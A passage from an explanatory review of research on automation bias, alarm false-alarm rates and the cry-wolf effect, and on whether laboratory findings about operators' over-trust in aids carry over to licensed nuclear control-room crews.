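The longer run did not produce more errors. This counts against the idea that reliance builds up gradually, though the numbers are small and 20 diagnoses is little experience compared with years in a control room. A single early failure had a much clearer effect. Of the 44 students who had seen one, two followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

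Students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly. When the aid was right, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their stated trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly after it had recovered. So training with failures may keep people checking without permanently damaging their trust. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then distrust it. Failures in training at least add no wrong advice to the running plant. However, the AutoCAMS results cover a single session, so they cannot show whether the benefit lasts for months.

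### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Incomplete checking can explain only some of these errors. In the experiment with three kinds of aid, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had checked incompletely.

Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the aid's error slowed down when the readings did not fit its diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid had been right. The students who missed it seem to have checked the readings as a routine, without taking them in.

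To test this, the researchers in the later experiment stopped each of the 88 students as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Six of the 11 who accepted it had not opened everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

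By comparison, only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings they had checked, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. However, the finding depends on very few people, and the simulation recorded mouse clicks, not eye movements, so a student could have opened a reading out of habit and looked elsewhere. Some students may also have seen the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, as the pilots remembered signs that were never there.

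Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias both result from how people distribute their attention. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and put less effort into checking it. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages them to put in even less. When the aid fails, they trust it less and put more effort into checking. People can withdraw attention by not opening a reading at all, or by opening it and hardly thinking about it. Manzey and colleagues compare the second to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at.

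On this account, a person's other tasks should affect how well they monitor automation, and there is some evidence that they do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people without pilot training had to notice engine problems in a flight simulation. They caught more than 70% of the problems when they monitored the engine themselves. When automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks to do by hand, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

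That result fits poorly with Bainbridge's picture of an operator who stops paying attention because nothing happens. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that both could be true, since attention can drift to private thoughts as well as to other work. They cite a simulator study in which pilots with highly automated controls and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead. It is unclear whether people daydream because they trust the automation or trust it more because they have stopped watching closely.

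### When it makes sense to check less

Checking takes time, so checking less is not always a mistake. In the AutoCAMS experiment with three aids, a student who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have diagnosed 18 of 19 faults correctly, or 95%. The group without an aid averaged about 91% over the same period. Merritt and colleagues also note that giving priority to manual tasks can be rational when an aid is very reliable.

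The value of a check depends on how often the aid is wrong, how likely the check is to reveal the error, and what the error would cost. Suppose an aid gives a wrong diagnosis once in 1,000 times, a check catches half of these errors, and acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $1 million on average. Each check then saves an average of $500, far more than a few minutes of an operator's time normally costs. The same check could be a poor use of those minutes if another urgent problem were waiting, and it saves nothing if the operator looks at the readings without taking them in.

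A high rate of commission errors therefore does not by itself prove that people relied too much on an aid. A better test is whether they skipped checks that were worth the effort. The AutoCAMS students skipped very few. In the experiment with three aids, they opened about 93% of the necessary readings and gradually stopped looking at useful but unnecessary ones, which Manzey and colleagues regard as sensible. Their most serious problem was failing to take in the readings they had opened, which has no obvious advantage.

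Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students whose mistakes hurt nobody and who had hours of practice rather than the years that operators have. Whether trained crews would behave the same way is disputed. The experiments also cannot show how often over-trust causes trouble in plants compared with overload. They do show that wrong advice can mislead someone who has the correct information on the screen, and reducing the number of alarms would not prevent that.

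### Aids that use machine learning

The experimenters decided in advance when the AutoCAMS aid would be wrong; it did not learn from data. More recent evidence suggests people rely on machine-learning systems in similar ways. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on general-purpose AI and finds evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis and other decisions made with AI. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

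In one randomised experiment in their review, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort resembles the AutoCAMS students' tendency to skip the most laborious checks. However, labelling data is much less demanding than running a process and has no immediate physical consequences.

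Bengio and colleagues also describe a study that bears on Bainbridge's concern about skills. Three months after clinicians began using AI to help them detect tumours, their ability to find tumours without it was about 6% lower. The study covered a longer period than any of the AutoCAMS experiments, and its participants were professionals doing their own jobs. But it is only one study, and Bengio and colleagues say that research on AI and the loss of skills is at an early stage and that more work is needed to support such findings.

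None of this newer evidence comes from plant operators. A conversational assistant in a control room could be harder to check than the aid in AutoCAMS. That aid chose from nine known faults, and a student could confirm or rule out most of them with a few readings. An operator who asks an assistant an open question about an unfamiliar upset may first have to work out which readings would prove its answer wrong.

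## The case that operators ignore alerts for good reason

An operator can also fail by ignoring a correct alert. Some researchers who study warnings see this as a reasonable response to alerts that have mostly been false, and they blame the alert rather than the operator. Their argument starts with arithmetic that applies equally to simple alarms and to warnings from machine-learning models.

### How a good detector gives mostly false alerts

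Suppose a detector monitors a pump for developing faults in one-hour windows. It alerts in 95% of the windows with a fault and in 5% of the normal ones. If 1 in every 200 windows has a fault, then 20,000 windows include 100 with a fault and 19,900 normal ones. The detector gives 95 true alerts and 995 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are true, with more than ten false alerts for each true one.

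Catching every fault would barely raise the share of true alerts, because 100 out of 1,095 is 9%. There are so many false alerts because the detector checks a huge number of normal windows. If it wrongly fired in only 0.5% of them, there would be about 100 false alerts, and the share of true alerts would rise to 49%.

Engineers usually cannot solve the false-alarm problem just by raising the alarm threshold. Vibration readings from healthy and failing pumps overlap, so a higher threshold also misses more faults. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this trade-off, separates the choice of threshold from the detector's sensitivity, d′, which measures how far apart the two sets of readings lie. It is calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The pump detector has a d′ of about 3.3. To catch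 95% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would need a d′ of about 4.2, which would require better sensors or a better model.

| Over 20,000 windows with 100 faults | Original detector | Same detector, higher threshold | Better detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts | 95 | 76 | 95 |
| Missed faults | 5 | 24 | 5 |
| False alerts | 995 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 43% | 49% |

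The right threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that most real alarm systems favour false alarms over misses. That can be the better choice. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

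Whether an operator should ignore an alert with a 9% chance of being true depends on what responding involves. If shutting down the pump costs $20,000 and an untreated fault costs $100,000, a shutdown pays only when the chance of a fault is above 20%. On those figures, the operator should keep the pump running after an alert from the original detector and stop it after one from the better detector. But checking the vibration trend takes almost no effort, and even an alert from the original detector raises the chance of a fault from 0.5% to about 9%. Skipping that check is therefore much harder to justify than keeping the pump running, unless the operator has no time or no other data to look at.

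### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when the warning system is silent. An operator with low compliance finishes other work before looking at a pump that has triggered an alert, while one with low reliance keeps checking the pump even when there is no alert, which takes time from other tasks.

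False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert may mean nothing, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn that a fault may not trigger an alert. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a test of this by Dixon and Wickens, whose participants monitored gauges during a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Participants monitored the gauges less well when the aid had added false alarms. When it had added misses, they did worse at the other tasks, presumably because they kept looking back at the gauges.

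Later experiments found a less clear division. When Dixon, Wickens and McCarley used aids that were 60% reliable, misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports the same asymmetry. Compliance depended only on how often alerts were true, while reliance also depended on how often silence was justified. So frequent false alarms can make operators both slower to respond to alerts and less willing to stop checking when there are none.

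Missed events can still sharply reduce reliance on an alarm system once operators know about them. Schuler recounts a study by Gérard and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant, where the tendency to act on alarms without checking them fell by roughly 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. The tendency to trust silence without checking fell by the same amount when the share of justified silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

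### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alerts, or not at all, after too many false ones. Getty and others found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, but slowly when only 25% were. The same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. About 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

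Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 30% of them, they will be right 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they ignored every alarm.

Manzey and colleagues studied this choice with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant control room. An automatic system checked containers of the finished product and raised an alarm if one seemed faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing sums to order chemicals. They had no other information about the container. For every student, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty across five groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were true.

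In the second half of the experiment, students in the group where 10% of alarms were true responded to only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Strategies varied widely among the 35 students for whom half the alarms or fewer were true: 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to all. Students in these groups also completed more chemical orders than those whose alarms were more often true, so ignoring alarms left time for useful work.

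Ignoring most alarms was rational here because of the scoring. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whichever kind of error they made. Operators would need a different strategy in a plant where a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary response. The experiment shows that people adjust to an alarm's record, but not that operators are right to do so.

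In the next three experiments, students could check an alarm against the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller, even when checking took more effort. But when students were given an additional task, they again ignored more alarms. This supports the view that people ignore alarms partly because the system gives them no practical way to tell which ones are true.

Schuler found a similar pattern across 22 studies in which people worked with an imperfect aid while doing another task. When the share of alerts that were true rose by 10 percentage points, the share people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. The 5-point figure is much less certain because it comes from only three publications.

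Trust is the usual explanation for this behaviour, but people may also respond based on how often they think an alarm is right. Wiczorek and Manzey raise this possibility in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* because recent research had failed to confirm that an alarm's reliability affects people's behaviour through their trust in it.

Even so, people ignore aids more than they should. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies find that people use alarm systems too little, and the person and the system together have often performed worse than the system would have alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that people depend more on an aid as it gets better, but their dependence falls further short of the best level. So the argument that people ignore alerts for good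 reason is most convincing when the alerts are poor. If a plant replaces a poor detector with an excellent one, its operators may still respond too little.

### How firm is the 70% figure?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help more than it harms. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

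This became a common rule of thumb, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, published in 2025, still cites a critical threshold of 70–75%. But the evidence for an exact figure is weak. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point to calculate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

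The figure also measures reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including normal cases in which it correctly gives no alert. This measure can mislead in a plant. A detector that never gave an alert would score 99.5%, and the original pump detector scores 95%, well above any proposed threshold, although 91% of its alerts are false.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The tool scored above their interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below it when they counted none of them. Controllers generally believed that the tool gave too many false or nuisance alerts.

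Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped, so that share does not provide a simple cut-off either. In one study they included, students searching a display did much better with an aid whose alerts were true only 23% of the time. But the search was their only task, so they could attend to every alert.

Whether an aid is worse than none also depends on how well the person would manage without it. *Understanding Is Key* describes simulations of a pasteurisation plant in which participants turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. A poor aid may then be worth using, even if the same person would do better without it on a quiet shift.

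### Alerts that show a likelihood

A yes-or-no alert doesn't show how strong the evidence is, because a reading just over the threshold produces the same alert as one far beyond it. A likelihood alert has several levels, such as "possible fault" and "probable fault", so the operator can respond to the more likely faults first. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, treat such alerts and access to the underlying data as two ways to counter the cry-wolf effect.

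The experiments have had mixed results. Schuler describes one from 1988 in which Sorkin and others gave six students either a yes-or-no alert or one with four levels while they followed a target with a joystick. Over roughly 8,000 trials, the four-level alert helped only when the joystick task was difficult. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and others, a likelihood display did not make people better at telling enemy submarines from other objects on a simulated radar, though it changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

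Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether the best alert format depends on how reliable the aid is. At Tsinghua University, 18 graduate students looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images of bags, with nine seconds per image. Zhou split them into three groups of six, whose aids were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and told each group its aid's figure in advance. Each student judged 100 bags with a two-level alert ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a four-level one. In a third format, the system hid the bags it classified as safe.

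Thirty of every 100 bags contained a forbidden item. The table shows how often a bag with each message was meant to contain one, calculated from Zhou's settings.

| Format | Message | 70% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | Danger | 50% | 79% |
| Two levels | Safe | 16% | 5% |
| Four levels | Danger | 69% | 89% |
| Four levels | Warning | 41% | 43% |
| Four levels | Possible safe | 20% | 22% |
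| Four levels | Safe | 9% | 2% |

With two levels, students told dangerous bags from safe ones better when the aid was more reliable, and each group did better on average than the aid alone. With four levels, they did worst with the most reliable aid. Their average d′ was 1.87, below the 2.56 the aid would have achieved alone. Zhou suggests that when an aid is nearly always right, the extra messages add little but still cause confusion. He recommends four levels for less reliable aids. For very reliable ones, he recommends either two levels or hiding the safe bags.

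The evidence supports only part of that advice. The two formats differed significantly only at 90% reliability. The case for four levels at 70% comes mainly from questionnaires and interviews, and the questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly. The result at 90% is also surprising, because only about 16 bags in 100 received one of the two middle messages. Students who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have done as well as the aid. With six people in the group, a few unusual participants could have produced much of the drop. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, which is questionable because the experiment was about when people do worse than the aid.

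The percentages in the table would not apply to a plant. If Zhou's 90% reliable aid monitored for a fault present in 1 of 200 windows, only about 4% of its two-level "Danger" alerts would be true, compared with 79% in the experiment, and only about 9% of its four-level "Danger" alerts would be true. An engineer who copied the labels without recalculating them would give operators a "Danger" message that was nearly always false.

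The tasks also differ. Each bag is a separate case that the screener only has to accept or stop. A plant fault develops over time, so an operator who sees a weak alert can often wait for the next reading, compare another instrument or send someone to look. Graded alerts could therefore be more useful in a plant than at a checkpoint. But the operator also has to work out what is wrong, and a likelihood does not help much with that. The general lesson that the format should suit the aid's reliability is plausible for plants, though Zhou's experiment does not test it there.

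### What operators can learn about an alert

The claim that operators ignore alerts for good reason assumes they know how accurate the alerts are. Board operators rarely get the kind of feedback given to the students in the simulated control room, who made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after every wrong one, and then saw a table of the system's actual hits, misses and false alarms.

Suppose an operator spends 1,900 hours a year at the board with the original pump detector. They will see about 95 false alerts and nine true ones, enough to learn that most alerts are false. But the detector will miss a fault only about once every two years, so they will have little idea how far to rely on it when it gives no alert. They may also never learn whether some alerts were true, because if they respond early by reducing the load on the pump, nothing may break even if there was a fault.

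A more serious fault might be 100 times rarer. A detector with the same error rates would then give that operator one true alert in about 11 years of work, after roughly 1,000 false ones. For most of a decade, the operator could not tell a detector that catches 95% of such faults from a broken one that catches none. Ignoring the detector is a sensible response to that experience, but the experience gives them almost no evidence about whether it would catch the fault.

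People also tend to judge imperfect aids too harshly. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that they expect automation to be perfect, so they give its errors too much weight.

A company can combine alarm logs and maintenance records from many years and many similar pumps, so it can learn more than a single operator. It could then tell operators how often each alert has been right. The benefit may be modest. In Schuler's experiments, participants who received such information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. But those participants got feedback after every trial, so the information could matter more to operators who might otherwise wait years for a single true alert.

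## The case that laboratory findings do not carry over to trained crews

Unlike the students in most experiments on over-trust, a licensed nuclear operator has trained for years, follows written procedures and works beside colleagues who can object to a bad decision. Some researchers think that, because of these differences, the harmful effects of automation found with students may be smaller or absent in a real control room.

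The main proponents are Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, which runs a nuclear control room laboratory at Halden. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they argue that studies in realistic settings show no reliable link between how much the automation does and operators' performance, workload or awareness of the plant's condition. They do not claim that automation is harmless.

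### The trade-off in dispute

Critics reject a claim that Christopher Wickens and others call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. According to this claim, as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but when it fails, they perform worse than people who had less automation, because they have lost track of the situation.

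The main evidence is a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014). It combined the results of 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. Each experiment also measured either how people coped when the automation unexpectedly failed or how well they understood the situation beforehand. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure.

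The harmful effects were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the fuel gas drum example, this is the step from naming the overflowing tower to recommending which valve to close. The pattern is plausible because an operator who still has to choose the valve must think about where the liquid is going. But it is a tendency across studies and does not appear in every experiment. Some AutoCAMS aids analysed information and others chose an action, yet students made about as many errors with either kind.

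If the boundary holds in plants, designers can simply have the aid diagnose and the operator choose the action. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that the data could support such design decisions for complex workplaces. The meta-analysts have since agreed that their analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex real-world settings. They say few such data existed when they wrote it.

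### Four studies in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four older studies that colleagues had run in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the plant and its control room in detail. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes all four.

In the most recent experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed. They had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of events, using performance scores, awareness measures, video, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed whenever a crew seemed to have fallen behind. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators had kept up. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected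 decline in performance was absent. The experiment varied staffing, displays and scenario complexity, but apparently not the degree of automation, so it cannot show how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

A study from 1998 raised doubts about the concept of degree of automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators replaced them by hand. Depending on the formula they used, they could get almost any ranking of the scenarios. If nobody can say which of two real tasks is more automated, a rule about the degree of automation is hard to apply to them. The problem is smaller for a single aid that comes in several versions, because each version can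 add a function to the one before.

The other two studies tested an aid of that kind, a computerised procedure system that guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of its steps. In a French simulator in 2002, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The presentation's summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but its list of possible explanations for the result describes most of them as engineers without a licence, who worked individually and did not have to use the system.

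The second procedure experiment, run at Halden the same year, started the dispute. Eight licensed crews worked with four versions of the system, from fully manual to highly automated. Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The right response was to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

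A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or a failed cooling pump, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events activated the pressure relief system again, so the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant and cooling too fast. Many crews did not find this obvious, and some never solved the problem.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect the crews' response time, performance or perceived workload. Their awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall. But the operators also reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures and poorer cooperation with the automation as its degree increased.

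### Was it a proper test?

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and a third researcher from the meta-analysis, together with Angelina Sebok, objects mainly that the aid in the Halden study did not fail. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when an aid breaks down or gives bad advice. At Halden, a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system worked correctly. A more capable aid that keeps working could easily help a crew deal with a fault somewhere else.

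Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, which could not start the next step until the valve had closed. The crews therefore did lose some of its help. But a halted procedure gives operators a reason to look for a problem, unlike a confident recommendation to close the wrong valve. The experiment therefore has little bearing on commission errors, and the objection stands on this point.

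The measure of awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that no one has properly validated a measure of awareness for process control, and that interrupting a crew to ask about current readings disturbs its work. This explains why they chose the questionnaire, but ratings of importance still do not test what operators knew at the time. The result is some evidence that automation did not make crews lose sight of the main issues, but not good evidence that they followed the plant's condition more closely.

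Wickens and colleagues also think the operators' own reports deserved more weight, since those reports are consistent with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the system or disliked it. Either explanation is possible. The crews performed no worse by the measures used, but professionals who say they are struggling may be closer to their limit than their scores suggest.

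The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the benefits of automation. This gap matters less because the two sides disagree mainly about automation's drawbacks.

### How much can eight crews show?

A small study can miss a real effect. Suppose eight crews each try two versions of an aid, and one version worsens their performance by half a standard deviation of the differences between crews. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, an experiment of that size would detect the effect only about one time in four. The effect would have to be more than twice as large to be detected four times in five. The finding of "no significant difference" at Halden was therefore compatible with a drop in performance that a plant manager would care about.

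Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that the original study may have had low statistical power. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they added data from two more scenarios in the same series and calculated a power of 94% for the larger dataset. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance. The p-values were 0.78 and 0.70, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

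This largely answers the complaint about power, but a smaller effect could still have gone unnoticed, because power is calculated for an effect of a particular size. And if the same crews ran the extra scenarios, the new data give a more precise picture of those crews but don't show whether others would behave the same way. A Bayesian analysis would suit the question better than a test that can fail to find an effect but can't provide evidence that there is none, because it directly compares the evidence for "no effect" with the evidence for an effect.

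The wider evidence on professionals is mixed. In their 2018 survey of studies from complex workplaces, Jamieson and Skraaning list an experiment with air traffic controllers in which the degree of automation made no difference on any of six measures. The survey also includes a full-scope simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which wrong information about ice harmed airline pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended an action. Those results are a strong reason not to assume that expertise protects people from bad advice.

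Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has shown the trade-off in nuclear crews, but Wickens and colleagues are also right that it hasn't been ruled out. The second point matters more for a plant about to install an aid. The Halden crews never received wrong advice, so their good results are no reason to expect that a crew will catch it.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute about the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what researchers should count as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that both very narrow and very broad definitions make models of human performance less useful. They propose three categories, which the fuel gas drum can illustrate.

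An elementary failure affects the automation itself, as when the program that predicts the drum's level loses power or has a bug. A systemic failure comes from the automation's dependence on other things. If a faulty gauge shows an empty drum, an aid that works as designed may advise the operator to keep the furnaces running. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents were systemic failures, because bad sensor data triggered an automatic system with a great deal of authority over the aircraft. The last category covers a poor fit between the automation and its users. For example, an aid might stop monitoring the drum during start-up without showing this on the screen.

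Skraaning and Jamieson believe experiments have relied almost entirely on elementary failures, usually a sudden and unexplained loss of function. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) checked this for automated driving by sorting 93 failure events from published studies. Most involved hidden or unexpected modes of operation, which counts against that belief. But only two studies included a systemic failure, so the experiments did lack variety, though not quite in the way Skraaning and Jamieson thought.

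In most experiments the aid fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. A plant operator may know that an aid is unreliable during start-up, or whenever a certain gauge gets dirty, and can check it more carefully at those times. Students in a laboratory lack this knowledge, so their results may exaggerate the danger for trained operators.

Laboratory results may also understate automation bias. Most studies include several failures in one session, and people tend to catch later failures more often than the first. Someone who works for years with a nearly perfect aid may only ever see a first failure. The Halden experiment has the same weakness, since its relief valve stuck in every scenario.

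### Licensed crews when procedures run out

If knowledge, procedures and colleagues protect crews from over-trust, they should also help when the procedures do not fit the situation. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, looked at how five crews handled such situations in the Halden simulator. The crews, of three to five licensed operators each, came from three nuclear plants. Their only decision aid was the emergency procedures, which tell operators how to deal with symptoms and do not require them to find the cause.

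In one scenario, a blast shook the plant. One steam generator developed a small leak, and eight minutes later a second began to leak much more heavily. Crews had to isolate both to avoid releasing radioactive material through their relief valves. The larger leak masked the smaller one because radiation from a big rupture can also register on nearby instruments, an effect operators call "shine". Crews could therefore reasonably attribute the readings to a single leak.

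The other scenario involved several leaks of reactor coolant that crews could not isolate. The best response was to look for them anyway, although the procedures did not require it. A process expert scored each crew from one to five on its main tasks.

| Crew | Average score, steam generators | Found both damaged generators? | Average score, coolant leaks | Searched for the leaks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
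| 1 | 3.8 | No | 3.3 | To a limited extent |
| 2 | 3.7 | No | 4.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.8 | Yes, after a hint | 2.3 | No |
| 4 | 2.7 | No | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 4.7 | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |

Only crew 5 found both damaged generators on its own. Its members kept several explanations open and spoke of a "ruptured steam generator or generators". Crew 3 found the second leak after an experimenter playing a field operator called to report radiation in both generators. Crews 1 and 2 suspected a second leak and sent someone to take samples, but never asked for the results.

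Having colleagues did not always help, because checking one another works only if the person in charge is willing to listen. In crew 4, two members repeatedly suggested testing the other generator. The supervisor believed that only one was leaking and did not act on this, and the crew soon dropped the idea.

Andersen and colleagues see two biases in this behaviour. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to explain away the rest. The other is misapplied expertise, because habits that worked well at the operators' own plant may have misled them in the simulated one. The procedures may have made matters worse. All the crews first tried to get samples from the steam generators, but all except one gave up after entering the emergency procedures. This resembles an omission error, except that the crews were following procedures rather than an automated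 aid.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Andersen and colleagues call their work exploratory. They reanalysed recordings made for another purpose, and the person who coded the behaviour already knew which biases he was looking for. Hindsight also makes it easy to call a crew biased for accepting "shine" as an explanation, even though that explanation would usually have been correct.

The scores also need careful interpretation, because two of the three tasks the expert scored in the coolant scenario were about identifying leaks, so crews that did not look for leaks were bound to do badly. On the third task, cooling the reactor down, crew 3 scored four without searching for leaks, while crew 5 searched hard and scored one. Andersen and colleagues note that crews who went beyond the procedures were generally no slower or less accurate. Crew 5 was an exception, and it had added to its workload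 by repeating one procedure while starting another.

Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that training and teamwork prevent this kind of error. Most of these licensed operators stuck with an early explanation, although they could have gotten better information by phone. An aid that gave the same wrong explanation would probably have made them more confident in it, but nobody has tested this with these crews.

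### Testing students and operators on the same task

Giving students and professional operators the same task is a direct test of how far laboratory results carry over. In the pipeline experiments on alarm rates, the professionals outperformed the students only at the higher of two rates, so experience seemed to matter most under pressure. Ulrich compared students and operators on the Rancor Microworld, a simplified nuclear plant simulator designed to let student experiments supplement expensive full-scope studies.

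The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments with novices on common control room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The NRC describes the fourth as further validation of the earlier findings, which suggests that novices can stand in for operators in some studies. But noticing that an aid is wrong may depend much more on knowledge of the plant than carrying out a common task does.

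None of the experiments with licensed crews described here tested an AI assistant, and the procedure system at the centre of the dispute dates from 2002. Recent work still examines automated procedures, including *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), which studied how the level of automation affects workload and trust. Unlike a procedure system, which follows steps that engineers wrote in advance, an assistant that answers in ordinary language can produce a plausible explanation that nobody has reviewed.

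Halden has started to study the failures that earlier experiments left out. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes a smaller laboratory with a simulated small modular reactor, built to study how systemic failures affect operators and what might help them cope. The operators work individually, so the experiments can show whether an expert notices a failure, but not whether a colleague would have caught one the expert missed.

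## Whether overload makes operators lean harder on advice

The overload that worries alarm engineers and the over-trust that worries automation researchers may be one problem. The Toledo board operators had no aid that could identify the source of the naphtha. With one that named the wrong tower at 6:10 p.m., just as 55 alarms came in over eight minutes, the overload might have made them more likely to believe it.

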